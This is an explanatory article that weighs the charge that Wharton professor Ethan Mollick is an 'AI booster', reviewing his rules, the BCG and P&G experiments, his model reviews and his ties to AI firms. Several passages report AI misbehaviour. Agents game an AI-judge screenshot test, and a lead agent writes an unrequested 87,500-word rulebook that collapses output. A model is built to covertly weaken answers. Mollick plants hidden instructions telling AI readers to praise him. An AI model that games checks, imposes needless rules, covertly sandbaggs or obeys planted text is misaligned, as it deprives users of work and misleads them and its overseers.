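# Ethan Mollick: the charge that he is an AI booster, and his replies

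## Who is Ethan Mollick, and how much influence does he have?

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he studies how artificial intelligence changes work, entrepreneurship and education. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he has become one of the best-known guides to AI for people who use it but do not build it. He writes a newsletter, One Useful Thing, and has written two books about AI, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and *Co-Existence* (2026). He also talks regularly to executives, teachers and officials.

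Critics charge that Mollick is an "AI booster", someone who promotes AI more strongly than the evidence warrants. They say he overstates what AI can do, relies on anecdotes where his claims need systematic evidence, plays down the harms, and is too close to the companies whose models he tests. These criticisms matter mainly because many people listen to him.

### From crowdfunding to chatbots

Mollick started out selling software. He told McKinsey that at 22 he was pitching large publishers what he calls the first paywall, which his college roommate had written and which The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal used for a while. He then went to MIT for an MBA and stayed for a doctorate, having decided that nobody knew what they were doing with start-ups.

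Mollick made his academic name at Wharton with research on crowdfunding. An older biography at Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, describes his article on the subject as the most cited in management over the previous five years. His Wharton faculty page, *Ethan Mollick*, lists a working paper with Jason Greenberg on crowdfunded companies that together earned about $358 million. They found that companies with a single founder survived longer than those started by teams, although many leading investors rarely back a lone founder. Mollick also designs teaching games. In one study, he and Valentina Assenova randomly assigned 27,082 players in a simulation of start-up fundraising to play founders or investors.

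The games led him to AI. He and Lilach Mollick, his wife and frequent co-author, told Edtech Insiders that their simulations had needed developers, instructional designers and fiction writers, and that once ChatGPT appeared, a single prompt could do 60 to 65 per cent of the job. So he came to language models as a teacher and a researcher of how firms adopt new technology. He does not build the models, and his authority comes from using them a great deal and studying other people who use them.

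Mollick writes about much of that use in his newsletter, *One Useful Thing*. He published twelve posts there between 12 March and 20 October 2026, including first impressions of new models, a guide to choosing one, and essays on how work is changing. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he says he writes every post himself and asks an AI for feedback only after he has a complete draft.

### The four rules

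Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Penguin Random House (2024) published on 2 April 2024, sets out four rules. He went through them that June on a podcast from Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs in emerging markets.

Mollick's first rule, "always invite AI to the table", means trying it on every task you have, because nobody, including its developers, can tell you in advance what it will do well in your job. His second, "be the human in the loop", rests on his view that AI beats a lot of people at parts of their jobs but not at the whole job, so people should stay involved and build on whatever they do best. His third is to treat AI like a person and tell it what kind of person to be. Without context, a model tends to give an average answer, and a persona, such as a marketing manager in Delhi who works with American technology firms, is a quick way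 to supply that context. His last rule is to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use, and to plan accordingly.

Mollick himself has reservations about the third rule. He told Big Think that pretending a computer is human is "the cardinal sin of AI researchers", and that someone who does it may become easier to persuade and slower to notice the machine's biases.

The first rule sounds the most like boosterism. "My argument has always been to use it for everything," he told Knowledge at Wharton, and he thinks about ten hours with a leading model will give most people a feel for it. But the advice is to try AI on all of your work, find out where it fails, and stop using it there. His own habits fit this reading. In WBUR's radio interview *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), he said he never asks AI for a topic, an outline or a first draft, because working out what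 he thinks is the point of writing. Afterwards he uses it heavily, for instance to get thirty versions of a sentence he is unhappy with. He said in TIME's *Ethan Mollick* (2024) that he would never use it to make hiring decisions, because research has shown it to be biased there.

The search only works for someone who can recognise a bad answer, so Mollick suggests starting with your own job, where you have the expertise to judge. That is sensible advice for a radio producer with twenty years' experience, but it helps a new graduate much less.

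### The jagged frontier and co-intelligence

The reason for trying everything is the "jagged frontier", a term Mollick and his co-authors use for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it fails. This boundary does not match how hard the tasks are for people. On the website for *Co-Existence* (2026), he asks readers to imagine a map with easy tasks near the centre, hard ones far out, and a wall around everything AI can do. The wall is irregular, with a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad inside it and reliably counting the objects in a picture outside.

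The limits of what AI can do also change, so examples soon go out of date. When Sana Labs interviewed Mollick in 2026, the host remarked that OpenAI had been able to announce only a couple of weeks earlier that ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". Models were already good enough by then to win Olympiad gold.

Co-intelligence is Mollick's name for a person and an AI working through a task together, with the person in charge. You prompt a chatbot, read the answer sceptically, add what you know and prompt again. (The word wobbles a little. In the publisher's blurb for the 2024 book it refers to the machine itself.)

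On 4 June 2026 Mollick declared this period over in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. He wrote that his first book was about "a world of chatbots and earlier AI models", though he did not call it out of date, exactly. He said that AI companies had always wanted agents, which complete a job by themselves, and that the first coding agents he considers real arrived in late 2025. He cited a report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that AI now wrote 80 per cent of the company's code. Someone who gives an agent a goal and gets back a finished product mostly skips the back-and-forth that "co-intelligence" described.

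Mollick drafted every chapter of his second book himself, partly because he finds long AI writing dull and thinks AI is poor at telling stories. But he used Claude Code to make the book's website, giving it a few instructions, the text and the cover. After asking for changes, he had a result he loved within minutes.

This was a real change of position, but it was foreseeable from his rules. Under them, people should stay in the loop because they are still better than AI at something, and should also assume that AI will keep improving. If it does, the reason for staying in the loop will sooner or later weaken. In 2024 his answer was that people should put more effort into what they are good at. *Co-Existence*, published on 20 October 2026, is about working with AI that is "sometimes, but not always, better than you", and he now asks when a person should hand work over to AI entirely.

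### How far his advice has travelled

The figures for his reach are good but incomplete. Penguin Random House (2026) calls *Co-Intelligence* a New York Times bestseller and a best book of the year in The Economist and the Financial Times, but gives no sales figure. Mollick says it has been translated into more than 25 languages, with the Netherlands and Korea as the biggest markets. His newsletter had 175,000 subscribers in September 2024, when TIME named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI, but that count is now more than two years old. The claim about citations concerns crowdfunding, so it shows his standing among management scholars, not whether anyone follows his advice on AI.

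Asking a chatbot about Mollick's reputation is no help because he has told AI systems how to answer. He hid a line on his old web page instructing them to say that AIs everywhere greatly respect his work, and he reports that for a while they often mentioned respecting it. His Wharton profile still carries a similar instruction, which ends with a note that it is a test.

All of these numbers count people who have come across him. Whether they then did anything differently is much harder to find out.

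Mollick clearly has access to managers. In spring 2024, Christopher Mims profiled him in The Wall Street Journal. The headline, reproduced in Analytics at Wharton's *Meet the AI Expert Advising the White House*, named the White House, JPMorgan and Google among those he advised. According to a summary of the profile, Philadelphia Today's *WSJ* (2024), he was meeting leaders of major companies two to four times a week and did not charge for the consulting. In 2023 he also advised the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. He also criticizes these audiences. On the Stanford Seed podcast, he said he likes to tell a firm such as Goldman Sachs that every child in Mozambique has better AI than the firm uses internally.

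But meetings alone don't show influence. Philadelphia Today gives no example of a company that changed a policy or reorganised a team on his advice, and neither did WBUR, which introduced him as an adviser to the White House and Fortune 500 companies. Even an example would be hard to interpret, because companies everywhere were adopting chatbots in these years. A bank that bought licences a month after hearing him speak might well have bought them anyway. Isolating his effect would require comparing firms that heard him with similar firms that did not, and nobody seems to have tried.

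Instead, there are occasional testimonials. A technical writer who reviewed *Co-Intelligence* on I'd Rather Be Writing describes trying AI on every documentation task, then giving it up for sorting bug reports and planning goals, where it worked badly. This follows Mollick's first rule exactly. The reviewer also borrows two terms from the research behind the book, "cyborg" for someone who uses AI throughout a task and "centaur" for someone who divides the work with it. But this is one enthusiast's account, and it doesn't establish whether the reviewer got the habit from the book or already had it and found a name for it there.

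The evidence of his influence on educators is slightly better, starting in his own classroom, where he sets the rules. He told Stanford Seed that he makes his students put their ideas through an AI tool that runs a pre-mortem, an exercise in which you imagine your product has failed and work out why. Wharton now lists his course Vibefounding. Students spend the opening sessions on prompts and setting up AI agents, and from the fourth session they use AI to speed up the usual steps of starting a company.

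He and Lilach Mollick also give their materials away. One of their papers sets out seven roles for AI in a class (tutor, coach, mentor, teammate, tool, simulator and student), describes the risks of each, and prints prompts that a teacher can copy. The prompts are probably his most direct influence on other people's teaching, because a teacher can use one the same afternoon. Darius Teter, who runs Stanford Seed, told him on air that he had found Mollick's prompts and shared them around the building. Teter did not say what the staff did with them, and a count of downloads, if one existed, would not show how people used them either.

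The College Board, which runs the SAT and the Advanced Placement exams, could change far more classrooms than Mollick can alone. Its president, Jeremy Singer, interviewed him for a podcast and wrote about what he took from the conversation in College Board's *AI Scholar Ethan Mollick on the Future of Learning with Jeremy Singer*. Singer came away thinking that students will need to judge drafts more than produce them, that AI may even out differences between people or widen them, and that handing too much thinking to AI is a bigger worry than cheating. He announced no change to any exam, but he publicly repeated Mollick's fourth rule and worries.

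Mollick's influence is easiest to trace in vocabulary. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper reporting an experiment on management consultants, introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier." Mollick is the third author, after Dell'Acqua and McFowland, and he was careful to share credit for the phrase when it came up at Sana Labs.

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted that he had come up with the term "jagged intelligence" for models that can solve complex mathematics but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the paper. Karpathy answered cheerfully that he was now doubting himself and might have come across it. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy. That seems a fair guess, though Karpathy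 did not confirm it.

By January 2026 there was a numerical index of jaggedness, set out by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind. They credit Dell'Acqua and colleagues with describing uneven performance as jaggedness, and list Mollick as one of several people who have since used the term. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation, capping extreme values (at three, in their example). The index is the standard deviation of those results across all the tasks, so a model that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything scores zero. In an example with two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its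 successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved most on the puzzles and had an index of 0.91.

The observation is much older. Morris and colleagues trace it to Hans Moravec, who pointed out in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easier for computers than basic perception. The 2023 paper added a memorable word for it and a reason for managers to care.

Official writers now use the word as well. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the press release for a report backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes AI performance as still "jagged". It puts the word in quotation marks but credits nobody, a sign that the word has caught on. Doug McMillon, the former chief executive of Walmart, uses the full phrase on the British publisher's page for *Co-Existence*, but he was endorsing the book, so his use is weaker evidence of how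 far the phrase has spread.

"Co-intelligence" has not spread the way "jagged" has. It seems to be used mainly in connection with the book, as when Teter used it while discussing *Co-Intelligence* with Mollick on the Stanford Seed podcast. "Jagged" named something that researchers, companies and governments all had to describe, regardless of who they thought should be in charge, while "co-intelligence" described one way of working with a chatbot. In June 2026, Mollick announced the end of co-intelligence in the title of a newsletter post.

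## Do his claims about AI go further than his evidence?

Critics say Mollick overstates what AI can do in two ways. First, they say he tries a new model on a few striking projects of his own, then draws conclusions about AI as a whole. Second, they say he is too generous in interpreting field experiments, which randomly assign real workers to do a job with or without AI. He co-authored two of the best-known of these studies.

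### Trying out Fable 5.2

His review of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good test of the first complaint. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether the model amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he admits, most actual jobs. He answers "almost", and calls the model "jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

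He gave it jobs in unrelated fields. It turned a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, using the code of two existing apps to work out how to colour the keys and read the knob. The console's six games ran first time. He also told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are about to fund, then read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. It turned W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course at the University of Michigan into a website covering all 35 major works on the list. It also wrote a research paper on entrepreneurship.

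Mollick also reported the failures. The first version of the Auden site was accurate but joyless, and he told the model it had made "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. Each repair took minutes, but the model did not detect any of these problems itself.

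The oddest failure came in his longest project, in which teams of AI agents built 3D worlds out of code. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recounts it in detail. The agents made 328 worlds in two days, but the quality varied and three teams had each produced a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. They turned "polish" into an exam, in which a new version had to beat the old one on twelve screenshots in a blind vote by AI judges. Some teams started fixing only what those screenshots showed, so the lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules. Twelve days later it had a rule book of 204 sections and 87,500 words that nobody had asked for, and output had dropped from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick had to set up a second team of agents as management consultants to get output back above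 thirty a day. The research paper grew to 182 pages in a similar way, because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and deleted nothing.

Someone who only wanted to sell the model would have left all this out. Readers can also check a fair amount of it, because Mollick linked to a demo of the business and to the Auden site. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also linked to the research paper and called the research interesting and useful.

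Mollick's small demonstrations are inexpensive to repeat, but his large projects cost much more. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, adapted the prompt with which Mollick had asked for "the most impressive thing" he could share with readers. With one prompt, about fifteen minutes and about 5 per cent of the weekly allowance on a $20-a-month plan, Turner got a working web page that writes a sentence as DNA, breaks it into short fragments with errors and tries to reassemble it. The 3D worlds, by Claude's own estimate, took about 25,000 agent tasks. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary on the review, found the review convincing but said he could not afford to test any of it, so he was "assuming Mollick's honesty (which I think is fair)".

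Even if Mollick reports his tests honestly, they are limited evidence because he chose the jobs and judged the results himself. A working website proves that the model can make one, but not how often it would fail at similar jobs. He writes that he would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the business plan. As a professor of entrepreneurship he is well placed to say so, but nobody graded the plan blind alongside real student plans. He also stopped before the business had any customers, partly because he worried that it would charge people for something poor. The model's own estimate of its chance of success was 20 to 40 per cent.

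His wording sometimes makes the evidence sound more systematic than it is. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) wrote that an earlier Fable model beat basically every other public model he had used "in experiment after experiment". These were single trials with no control group. One produced a ten-page rhyming poem about a haircut in which every word starts with s, a poor guide to how the model would handle an insurance claim. His label "Jagged AGI" is also loose. He had already used it in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were far weaker than Fable 5.2.

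The first complaint is partly right. His demonstrations are good evidence that a model can do something people did not expect. But "as good as most human experts at most tasks" is a claim about averages, and supporting it would require testing models and experts on the same fair sample of tasks.

### The experiment with 758 consultants

Mollick has much better evidence about what AI does for workers. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the team behind the "jagged frontier", ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in prompting.

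About half of the participants, 385 people, worked on tasks the researchers expected to fall inside the frontier. They had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and answer 18 questions about it, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Three MBA students, who did not know who had used AI, scored each answer from 1 to 10.

The other 373 got one business case, designed to fall outside the frontier. They had to use a spreadsheet and interviews to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. Other graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive it was.

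| Averages from Dell'Acqua and colleagues | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Inside: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Inside: quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Outside: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Outside: persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taking the two AI groups together, consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more of the shoe tasks than those without it, worked 25.1 per cent faster and wrote answers that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. On the business case, they were about 19 percentage points less likely to be right. About 65 per cent of them got it right, compared with 84 or 85 per cent of consultants without AI, so wrong answers were more than twice as common. The wrong answers were also more persuasive when consultants had used AI, so a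 manager would find them harder to catch.

The training results are awkward for Mollick, who teaches people to prompt and contributed to this part of the study. Training helped a little on the shoe task, but on the business case the trained group scored about ten points lower than the people who got GPT-4 without training. That gap could be chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the training helped there.

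These numbers may not hold for other models, workers or tasks. The model was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, most of the participants were early in their careers, and the main tasks took 90 minutes at most. A newer model might well solve the business case, which would make the measured 19-point fall out of date. But the fall happened because people trusted a fluent answer and stopped checking, and they might do so even more with a model that is usually right.

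BCG's part in the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues also deserves some suspicion. Three of the nine authors work at the firm's Henderson Institute, and BCG helped design the tasks and collected the data. A consultancy has an interest in hearing that consultants do better with AI. But the team registered its main analyses in advance, and BCG let it publish a result in which the firm's own staff did worse with AI on a task similar to its job interview. When design experts regraded all the shoe answers, they found even larger gains. The size of the gains depends on what graders judge, though. A separate check that scored only the creativity of individual shoe ideas found gains of 12 to 14 per cent.

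The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. The researchers tested the shoe tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could do them well from simple prompts, and they reworked the business case until GPT-4 could not do it well, so neither result shows GPT-4's average effect on consulting work. To judge whether GPT-4 would help it overall, a firm would need to know how much of its work resembles the shoe tasks and how much resembles the business case. The experiment can't show that, and it included only one task like the business case.

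### What Mollick told his readers

Mollick announced the study in *Centaurs and Cyborgs* in September 2023, on the day the working paper came out. He began by saying that people kept asking whether AI was a big deal for the future of work, and that the paper strongly suggested the answer was "YES". He wrote that consultants with GPT-4 had done better "on every dimension" and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality.

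The gains in speed and tasks completed are the same in the published paper, but the gain in quality fell to about 32 per cent. Mollick had warned that the working paper had not been peer reviewed and might contain mistakes. But the journal version did not appear until March 2026, as Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes, so the working paper's higher figure had two and a half years to circulate.

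Mollick also reported the bad result. His post has a section on the business case, with the correct numbers, and he warns there that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI is very good. He also mentions that the AI-assisted answers were rather similar. A reader who stopped after the third paragraph would have missed all of this, but most newspapers would have used the same order.

Mollick goes beyond the data when he gives advice. He wrote that many consultants got the benefits of AI without the errors, and that the key seemed to be sharing the work with it as a "centaur" or a "cyborg". Becoming one, he wrote, "is not hard" and mostly takes enough use of AI at work. But the researchers didn't randomly assign consultants to work in these ways, so the better consultants may have both avoided the errors and had more sensible habits. The one thing the researchers did assign at random was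 the training, and its results don't support the idea that a little more familiarity with AI would have prevented the errors.

He also wrote that too few people were thinking about what happens once a technology lifts everybody to the level of the best. The weaker half of the consultants gained more from AI than the stronger half, but the tasks had been chosen to suit AI. He was right about his forecast. He was "very confident" that at least two companies would release models more powerful than GPT-4 within a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did.

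### A teammate at Procter & Gamble

The second experiment came closer to ordinary work. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others, covers 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble who spent a day developing product ideas for real problems in their own business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, either alone or in a pair with one person from the commercial side and one from research and development. Experts then graded the proposals.

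Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people working alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. An improvement of 0.37 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person with AI raised the score by only 0.02 standard deviations. People working alone with AI also finished about 16 per cent sooner than those working alone without it.

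This is good evidence that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to a proposal, but the word "teammate" suggests rather more. The graders judged ideas on paper, after one day, and no product had to be manufactured or sold. The experiment also had no task like the business case in the earlier BCG study, on which AI led people astray, so it could not detect that kind of harm.

### Good enough for what?

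Both experiments found that AI raises average quality, but you can accept that and still think Mollick makes too much of it. In *Five things I believe about actually-existing AI today*, written around mid-2025, the media scholar Dave Karpf argues that generative AI is best for "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for deciding what would be good enough and stopping once you reach it. Karpf's examples are a 50-page report that nobody will read, the minutes of a routine call and the itinerary for a family trip to Disneyland. He expects AI to change work about as much as the word processor did. He does not mention Mollick, but if he is right, "use it for everything" is poor advice for anyone whose job depends on doing their best work.

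The BCG results fit his argument quite well. With AI, the average answer's score rose from 4.4 to just under 6 out of 10, which is better but not brilliant. The Procter & Gamble results fit less well, because pairs with AI were especially likely to produce proposals in the top tenth. His argument is also now out of date as an account of the most that AI can do. As Mowshowitz notes, Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which is well beyond writing a good enough memo.

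Karpf's other point has held up better. He says the people who decide what counts as good enough are usually business owners, who may care more about cost than a doctor or an editor would. The experiments don't test this, since the researchers set the standard and paid for the grading. Satisficing also requires stopping once the work is good enough, and the agents Mollick left to polish his 3D worlds kept going past that point.

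### From tasks to finished work

Companies may not produce much more even when AI makes people faster at tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this in software, and MIT Sloan described their findings in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. The extra code may be waiting for someone to test it, or much of it may not be worth shipping. Either way, a manager who expected 25 per cent more business because the BCG study found people worked 25 per cent faster would be disappointed.

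The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to Mollick's definition of AGI by giving models its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 did best, meeting an average of 82 per cent of the graders' criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent. Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, so this doesn't settle how AI compares with most experts. But the results are better evidence than a handful of projects that Mollick picked, because Epoch needed the work done and set a pass mark. The models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Mollick had described much the same weaknesses a week earlier,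 so he was right about where the gaps were, even if he understated their size by saying "almost".

His fourth rule, that today's AI is the worst you will ever use, has much better support. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all the test's puzzle environments and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a test like this can overstate progress at work, because companies train models for the kinds of task that are easy to grade. But AI has also improved on Epoch's own tasks. In February one of Epoch's researchers tried to hand his job to AI, and it failed every task. In October Fable 5.1 averaged 65 per cent, and Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent only weeks later, though the two rounds may not be strictly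 comparable.

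## Is he too close to the AI companies?

Mollick often publishes his review on the day a model comes out because its developer has already let him use it. This early access gives his readers an experienced tester's opinion straight away. But he relies on the companies for that access and they can withdraw it, which could bias even an unpaid reviewer.

### How early access works

AI developers choose who gets early access to their models. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners" before releasing it in April 2026. Large customers get early access too. On launch day, Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank of New York had been testing GPT-5.5 in recent weeks and had early access to models from rivals such as Anthropic. The bank's chief information officer called the improvements meaningful, so OpenAI got some publicity as well as feedback.

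Mollick says he has signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with AI companies, but he doesn't say what they cover. An NDA usually stops a tester from writing about a model until launch day. It can also cover more, such as faults the company fixed before release.

A company can also choose testers who already like AI. The economist Tyler Cowen also had early access to GPT-5. In his Marginal Revolution post *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), he called it the best learning tool he had and ended with a link to Mollick's equally warm review. Both reviews could be favorable because OpenAI picks enthusiasts or because the model was good.

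Testers may soften their criticism of a model to keep their early access. Without it, Mollick could still buy a subscription, and in *The Overhang* (2026) he mentions that he pays for his ChatGPT account. But his reviews would come out days later, when fewer people would be looking for them.

Readers can't check a launch-day review until they have used the model themselves. They had three days to try Claude Fable 5 before the US government made Anthropic withdraw it over a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in Mowshowitz's newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Some readers have to wait longer because of the cost, as Downes did with Fable 5.2.

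### What Mollick discloses

Mollick made his fullest statement about his ties to the AI companies at the end of his August 2025 review of GPT-5 in One Useful Thing: "I take no money from any of the AI Labs, including OpenAI." He added that he has no agreements with them besides NDAs, and that he doesn't show them posts before he writes them (presumably he meant before he publishes them). In *Sign of the future*, his One Useful Thing review of GPT-5.5, he begins by saying that he had early access, and ends by saying that he takes no money from any AI lab and that OpenAI had not seen the post.

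He is less consistent elsewhere. Mollick opened his June 2026 review of Fable 5 by mentioning his early access, and in November he wrote that he had used Fable 5.2 "quite a bit before its public launch". But in *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3*, which he published on One Useful Thing the day Google launched the model, he wrote only that he had been testing it. Readers could work out that he had probably got it early, but he didn't say so or repeat that he takes no money. His February 2025 review of Claude 3.7 has the same gap. He published it the day Anthropic released the model, which he had already been using for a few days.

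No payment has come to light in either case, so this looks like untidy disclosure. Ending every review with the same two-sentence disclosure would fix it.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist with a large newsletter, wrote in his introduction to their recorded conversation, *Ethan Mollick on AI* (10 November 2026), that Mollick evaluates all the new models independently and that no AI company funds him. Topol thought this put him in a "rarified group of experts". But Topol gave no source and was introducing his own guest, so his statement adds little to Mollick's own.

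### Money, institutions and contacts

Mollick's statements about payment cover only money from AI labs. Neither of the two full statements mentions speaking fees, any stake he might have in start-ups that build on the labs' models, or free use of the models. Free use could be worth a lot to someone who runs projects as large as his.

Mollick has a financial interest in AI as a whole, and he doesn't hide it. He opened the Fable 5.2 review by thanking readers for making *Co-Existence* a bestseller, with a link to buy it. If people lost interest in AI, his books would sell worse, whichever company's model he had praised. This gives him a reason to tell readers that AI matters, but no reason to prefer Claude to Gemini.

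The institutional money goes to Wharton, where Ethan and Lilach Mollick co-direct the Generative AI Labs, according to the school's website. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Wharton alum donates $5 million to launch AI lab for organizational innovation* (2025) reports that Mark Pincus, a Wharton graduate, had made the largest gift of its kind to the Labs. Pincus founded the games company Zynga, which doesn't develop the models Mollick reviews, but his gift is meant to explore "innovative AI applications," a purpose that presupposes AI is worth applying.

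Wharton's tie to OpenAI is more direct. On 29 May 2024 the school announced an AI initiative and a partnership with the company, according to the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (*Wharton establishes new artificial intelligence initiative, partnership with OpenAI*). The school was also building an open-source learning platform, according to BestColleges' *Wharton Ramps Up AI Investments*. In *Why Wharton Is Going All-In On AI*, Ethier (2024) quotes the dean, Erika James, as saying AI was "poised to fundamentally transform every sector of business and society". After such a public commitment, it would be awkward for Wharton if its best-known AI professor concluded that the technology was disappointing.

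How worried readers should be about the partnership depends partly on who pays whom. OpenAI would have more influence over Wharton if it funded research there than if it only sold the school software, because a customer can switch suppliers.

Mollick's reviews of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 don't mention the partnership his school announced with OpenAI, which is the closest they come to an undisclosed tie. His statement that he has no agreements with the labs besides NDAs can still be true, since it is only about himself and not his employer. The partnership was public, but readers who have just been told that he has no agreement with OpenAI would probably like to know about it.

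The Labs have still published results that AI companies won't like. For one study in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* (2024), researchers asked small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for help making regulated drugs, across 126,000 conversations. Adding classic persuasion techniques raised the share of requests the models complied with from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. In another study, of about 26,000 tests, AI shopping agents became less predictable as researchers gave them more context, such as a screenshot of a single review.

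Mollick also knows many people in the industry. In 2024 he was advising companies including Google, reportedly without charging, and BCG staff co-authored the consulting experiment, though BCG doesn't develop the models. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he talks regularly with industry leaders, and that from those conversations their concern about security seems real to him, not "just a fig leaf".

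Mollick's closeness to the companies seems most likely to mislead him about whether their executives care about security. His impression that they do comes from conversations with people who have good reason to give that impression, and nobody else can check it. His claims about models are easier to check, because he can test a model and readers can repeat some of the tests.

### A message from Anthropic

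In a February 2025 review in One Useful Thing, Mollick placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a new generation of models he called "Gen3". He defined these as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> basic mathematical operations, over ten times as many as for GPT-4. After he published the review, Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 was not a model of that size and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He changed the post and added a note at the top explaining what Anthropic had told him.

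He handled this well. He told readers both who had contacted him and what he had changed, when he could have edited the text quietly. The correction also made the model sound smaller than he had first said, which you would not expect from a publicist.

But the note still helped Anthropic a little, because a strong model that cost little to train is good advertising. Mollick also passed on the company's assurance that future models would be "much bigger". Neither he nor his readers could verify the figures. Before the correction, TechSpot had already repeated the mistake, citing his post for the idea that Claude 3.7 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were a "quantum leap" in training compute. The correction also spread when the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog on 2 March.

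### Has access changed a verdict?

There is no evidence that early access has stopped Mollick from criticising AI models. He had early access to GPT-5, which automatically set how much reasoning to use for each request, and his review called the choice somewhat arbitrary. When he asked it to draw an otter using a laptop on a plane, about two times in three it treated the task as easy and produced a poor picture. He still got early access to GPT-5.5 eight months later. In that review he complained that the model wrote flat fiction with ornate sentences and characters who all talk alike, and he thought the hypothesis of a research paper it wrote was not very interesting.

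Some of his complaints would be easy for a company to forgive, because they are complaints that the companies are hiding how good their best models are. In 2023 he wrote that AI labs had given users no documentation, and that OpenAI was putting people off by making its "bad" AI free. He also worried that people might not get the good version of GPT-5. His complaints about fiction and research are better evidence of independence, because they are about the best models themselves.

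In his launch-day review of GPT-5, Mollick wrote that its automatic switching would be helpful for most people. Two days later, in a post that Willison quotes, he warned that anyone who didn't pay and know which version to pick would sometimes get "one of the worst AIs available". He may have been gentler on launch day because he wanted to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but new information is enough to explain the change. He had written the review before OpenAI released any official benchmarks, and in the later post he cited new rankings from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put GPT-5 first at its highest setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

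Within hours of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers objected to a paragraph in its 319-page safety document. Anthropic had built the model to give weaker answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, then apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, noted that Mollick "did not focus on the restrictions". She named him and Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, as prominent people who had not criticised the limits.

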